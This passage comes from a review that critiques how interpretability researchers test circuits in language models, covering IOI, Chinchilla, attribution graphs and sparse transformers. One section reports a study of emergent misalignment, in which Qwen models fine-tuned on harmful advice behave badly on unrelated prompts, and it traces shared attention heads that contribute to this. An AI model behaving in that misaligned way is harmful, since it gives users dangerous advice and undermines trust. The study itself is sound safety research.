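Three of them reached 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit probably supplies only the head's values, not its queries or keys, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would then lower the score of "John" more, and the circuit would choose the right name without the S-Inhibition heads or the ordinary name movers.

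Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't necessary. When they excluded all three, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixed IOI prompts, but they found accurate circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. This is weak evidence, because when the prompts are separated, a circuit can produce the right name by using its position. Wang and colleagues had mixed the two orders to block that shortcut.

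### Stricter criteria or several explanations

One response to competing circuits is to apply stricter criteria. Chen and colleagues' main search rewarded correct answers, which many different circuits can give. When they used Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 if the search rewarded correct answers, but 0.34 if it rewarded matching the model's full output distribution. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov likewise expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. But stricter criteria don't guarantee a single circuit, as the tied connections in the logic-gate network show.

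Chen and colleagues prefer to accept several circuits as valid. They argue that if each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, many different sets of edges will have nearly the same total. For example, edges that contribute 1 and 4 have the same total as edges that contribute 2 and 3. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with model size that such matches become unavoidable. The proof assumes that contributions add approximately linearly and that the correct answer scores far enough above the alternatives for small differences not to matter.

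Several circuits can each be sufficient, so it is reasonable to accept them all when sufficiency is the only claim. The circuits for copying in Pythia even seem to be versions of one mechanism. But Chen and colleagues also say that their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation. Their main accuracy test can't establish this because it sets more than 95% of the edges to zero, and the remaining edges may then work differently than they do in the intact model.

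If several circuits are valid, a benchmark with a single reference circuit can reject a good one. The second of Chen and colleagues' two circuits has perfect accuracy, but it would look almost entirely wrong if it were scored by overlap with the first. Gupta and colleagues' models largely avoid this problem because their training suppresses alternative circuits. A search that succeeds on those models may therefore find only one of several working circuits in an ordinary language model.

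## The same tests on larger models and on learned features

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for Wang and colleagues to patch one by one. Chinchilla 70B has 5,120. Counted the same way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Chinchilla has about 40 million. Researchers working on larger models usually test only part of a circuit or build the circuit from units other than heads.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

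Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection. The model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter. The paper covers only the second step, which smaller models in the family can't do. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time.

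The researchers worked backwards from the output. They held the final normalisation factor constant, which let them calculate every component's direct effect from one run of the model. For each component, they took its contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to the logits for A, B, C and D. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect.

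Lieberum and colleagues tested these 45 components together by running the model on one question and inserting the components' outputs from another. This recovered most of the model's normal accuracy on the second question. The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had picked components that write directly to the output, and by that stage the inserted values already contain the answer. They note that this kind of patching finds only a cross-section of the circuit.

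Patching the components one at a time showed that the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had a larger total effect than direct effect, because it mainly moves information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it. Lieberum and colleagues say that a list of components chosen by direct effect should also be filtered by total effect, to remove those whose effects later layers cancel out. But the total effects varied widely between prompts, and nearly all were negative when the right answer was B. The researchers couldn't explain this and left out the filter.

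They then examined what they call correct letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter. They hypothesized that the query represents something like "the second item in the list" and matches the key of the second label. For ordinary questions, they could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. They tested the hypothesis by changing the prompts.

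| Change | Result with compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Other separators, or no introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers as labels | the heads seem not to contribute, and Chinchilla itself does badly |

If the three dimensions represented only an item's place in the list, random letters should have worked as well as A to D. The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the usual directions but were weaker. The heads therefore seem to use both the item's place and something specific to the familiar letters. The result with numbers is less useful for testing the hypothesis, since the model can hardly do that version of the task.

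### Graphs drawn in a substitute model

One attention head can do unrelated jobs in different texts, which is a reason to build circuits from smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses learned features, which a second network learns to extract from the model's activations. Only a few features are active on any given word, and many have a meaning people can describe.

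Their second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Substituting these predictions for the real outputs produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, after the researchers had excluded easy prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident.

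To study a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. They then use the corrected model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output.

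The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the same size, and its last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

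In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the graph correctly predicts which features increase and which decrease.

They then made the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes, so short chains of features are more trustworthy than long ones.

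Some of the checks were almost certain to succeed. With attention frozen, one feature directly affects the next through the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". A more informative test is whether changing feature A also affects feature C when the graph connects them only through B. The researchers also usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported results for the layers with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a general explanation than a precise one.

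Attribution graphs don't show why the model attends where it does. In one example, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph shows that features for the text after "(B)" lead to the answer "B", but not how the model selected that option. In Chinchilla, this selection takes place in the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads, so attribution graphs miss a step that the older method partly explained.

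The transcoder's errors can hide other steps. Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

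### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model rather than the method. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

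They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels rather than whole heads) that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each node outside that set with its average over the training data.

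This average contains much less information about the task than Wang and colleagues' average over sentences from the same template, so the circuit has to supply more of that information itself. Patching between paired prompts would also have been an easier test. In a task about whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them can't find the part of the circuit that keeps track of the name. Gao and colleagues tried patching early on and got good scores but unsatisfying circuits.

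On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits also passed a necessity test.

The strongest evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether a model closes one or two levels of brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both kinds of input caused errors in the complete model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These successful predictions about new inputs don't depend on any choice of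 ablation.

The circuits still do not fully pass causal scrubbing, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with those from other texts was a much harder test than replacing them with averages, and activations that supposedly meant the same thing were interchangeable for only some tasks. The researchers also rescaled each pruned model's logits before scoring it, and they are unsure whether this is justified. They interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

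Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. So they also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results suggest that the two models have corresponding representations, but not that they use the same circuit.

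*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. In sparse models, the roles of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, but this was not true of ordinary models, including Pythia-70M. Findings about circuits in sparse models may therefore not apply to the models people use.

### Do misaligned models share a circuit?

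Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. A fourth version, fine-tuned on harmless medical advice, served as a control.

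Misalignment shows up over a whole response, so there is no single right token to compare with a wrong one. Haseeb and Tahir used 69 prompts, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned response. The medical model had written both responses. They used 50 pairs for the search, 10 for validation and 9 for the final tests. For each of the three misaligned models, the search worked as follows:

1. They averaged the model's activations over the misaligned responses and over the aligned ones. The difference between the averages gave a direction associated with misalignment.
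2. They ran the original Qwen model on each prompt, replacing one head's output with that of the fine-tuned model.
3. They measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23, at the end of the prompt, towards the direction from step 1.
4. They repeated this for all 368 heads before that layer and kept the five with the largest average effect.

Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If five of the 368 heads were picked at random for each model, the three sets would almost never share even one head. But the models were all fine-tuned from the same model, and the study doesn't rank the heads of the harmless medical model, so the same heads might also stand out after other kinds of fine-tuning.

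Next, Haseeb and Tahir let the models write their own responses while replacing the outputs of the five chosen heads with those of the original Qwen model. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Another language model judged the responses. The table shows the share that it rated as coherent but misaligned, out of 144 responses to the nine test prompts.

| Model | No replacement | Five chosen heads | Random heads (average) |
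|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did, and the responses remained at least as coherent. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the behaviour. They aren't the only cause, since the medical model still produced more than half of its misaligned responses.

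The reverse experiment, putting all five heads' outputs into the original model, also had a partial effect. On the validation prompts, it moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction by 22% of the distance to the medical model, 48% to the finance model and 52% to the sports model. This doesn't show how much misaligned behaviour the heads would produce on their own.

To find out whether the three shared heads do the same thing in each model, Haseeb and Tahir copied their outputs from one misaligned model into another. Both models read the same fixed responses. Let S be the model's preference for the misaligned response over the aligned one, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token. The score was

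recovery = (S with donor's heads − S with original Qwen's heads) / (S with own heads − S with original Qwen's heads)

A score of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the finance model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, but their effect is fairly small. Replacing the three heads with the original ones changed S by about 0.06 to 0.12, whereas fine-tuning had raised it by about 0.29 on the ten validation prompts. On one of the nine test prompts, the replacement made all three models favour the misaligned response more.

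As a benign control, Haseeb and Tahir took the five heads chosen for the medical model and replaced the same heads in the harmless medical model. Its preference hardly changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, so the replacement doesn't just push every model towards aligned responses. However, harmless training may have changed these heads very little, in which case restoring their original outputs would do almost nothing. Replacing heads changed each model's score on 30 maths questions by at most one question, but this test is too small to rule out other damage.

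Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the models share heads that causally contribute to misalignment, but say they haven't shown that the set is complete or minimal. The evidence supports shared components rather than a shared circuit, because they didn't trace the connections between the heads and searched only attention heads, although the fine-tuning had also changed the MLPs.

### Which controls get dropped, and why

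None of these four studies removes the same parts from both the circuit and the full model, as Wang and colleagues did to test completeness. None reports repeating its search on resampled prompts to see whether it finds the same parts. Model errors also get little attention. Lieberum and colleagues chose six subjects in which Chinchilla does especially well, and Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their replacement model only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly. Zhang and colleagues' results on 2- and 8-billion-parameter models suggest that using prompts a model handles well can make a circuit look more accurate than it is.

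These tests are harder to apply to larger models and learned features, partly because of the computation required. Patching 40 million edges separately would take 40 million runs per prompt, so researchers use direct effects or gradient estimates instead, which can miss components that act through others. Some tests also have no obvious equivalent. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so there is no set of prompts to resample, and measuring a behaviour like misalignment requires a judge or a learned direction instead of a logit difference. Even tests that are practical to run can be hard to interpret, which led Lieberum and colleagues to give up filtering by total effect. People also have to label and group the parts by hand, which limits how many circuits they can study.

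But the compute required doesn't explain every omission. Lieberum and colleagues patched their 45 components together but didn't report a comparison with 45 random ones. Each random set would have needed only about as many runs as the original test. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests circuits by real ablation in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Punzo and colleagues used several controls when they studied how models distinguish people from things. Their study included three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They accepted the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, which contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other models. Random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Searches on three different samples of prompts found largely the same edges, with Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0. But the circuits worked unevenly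 on other tasks that involve the same distinction.
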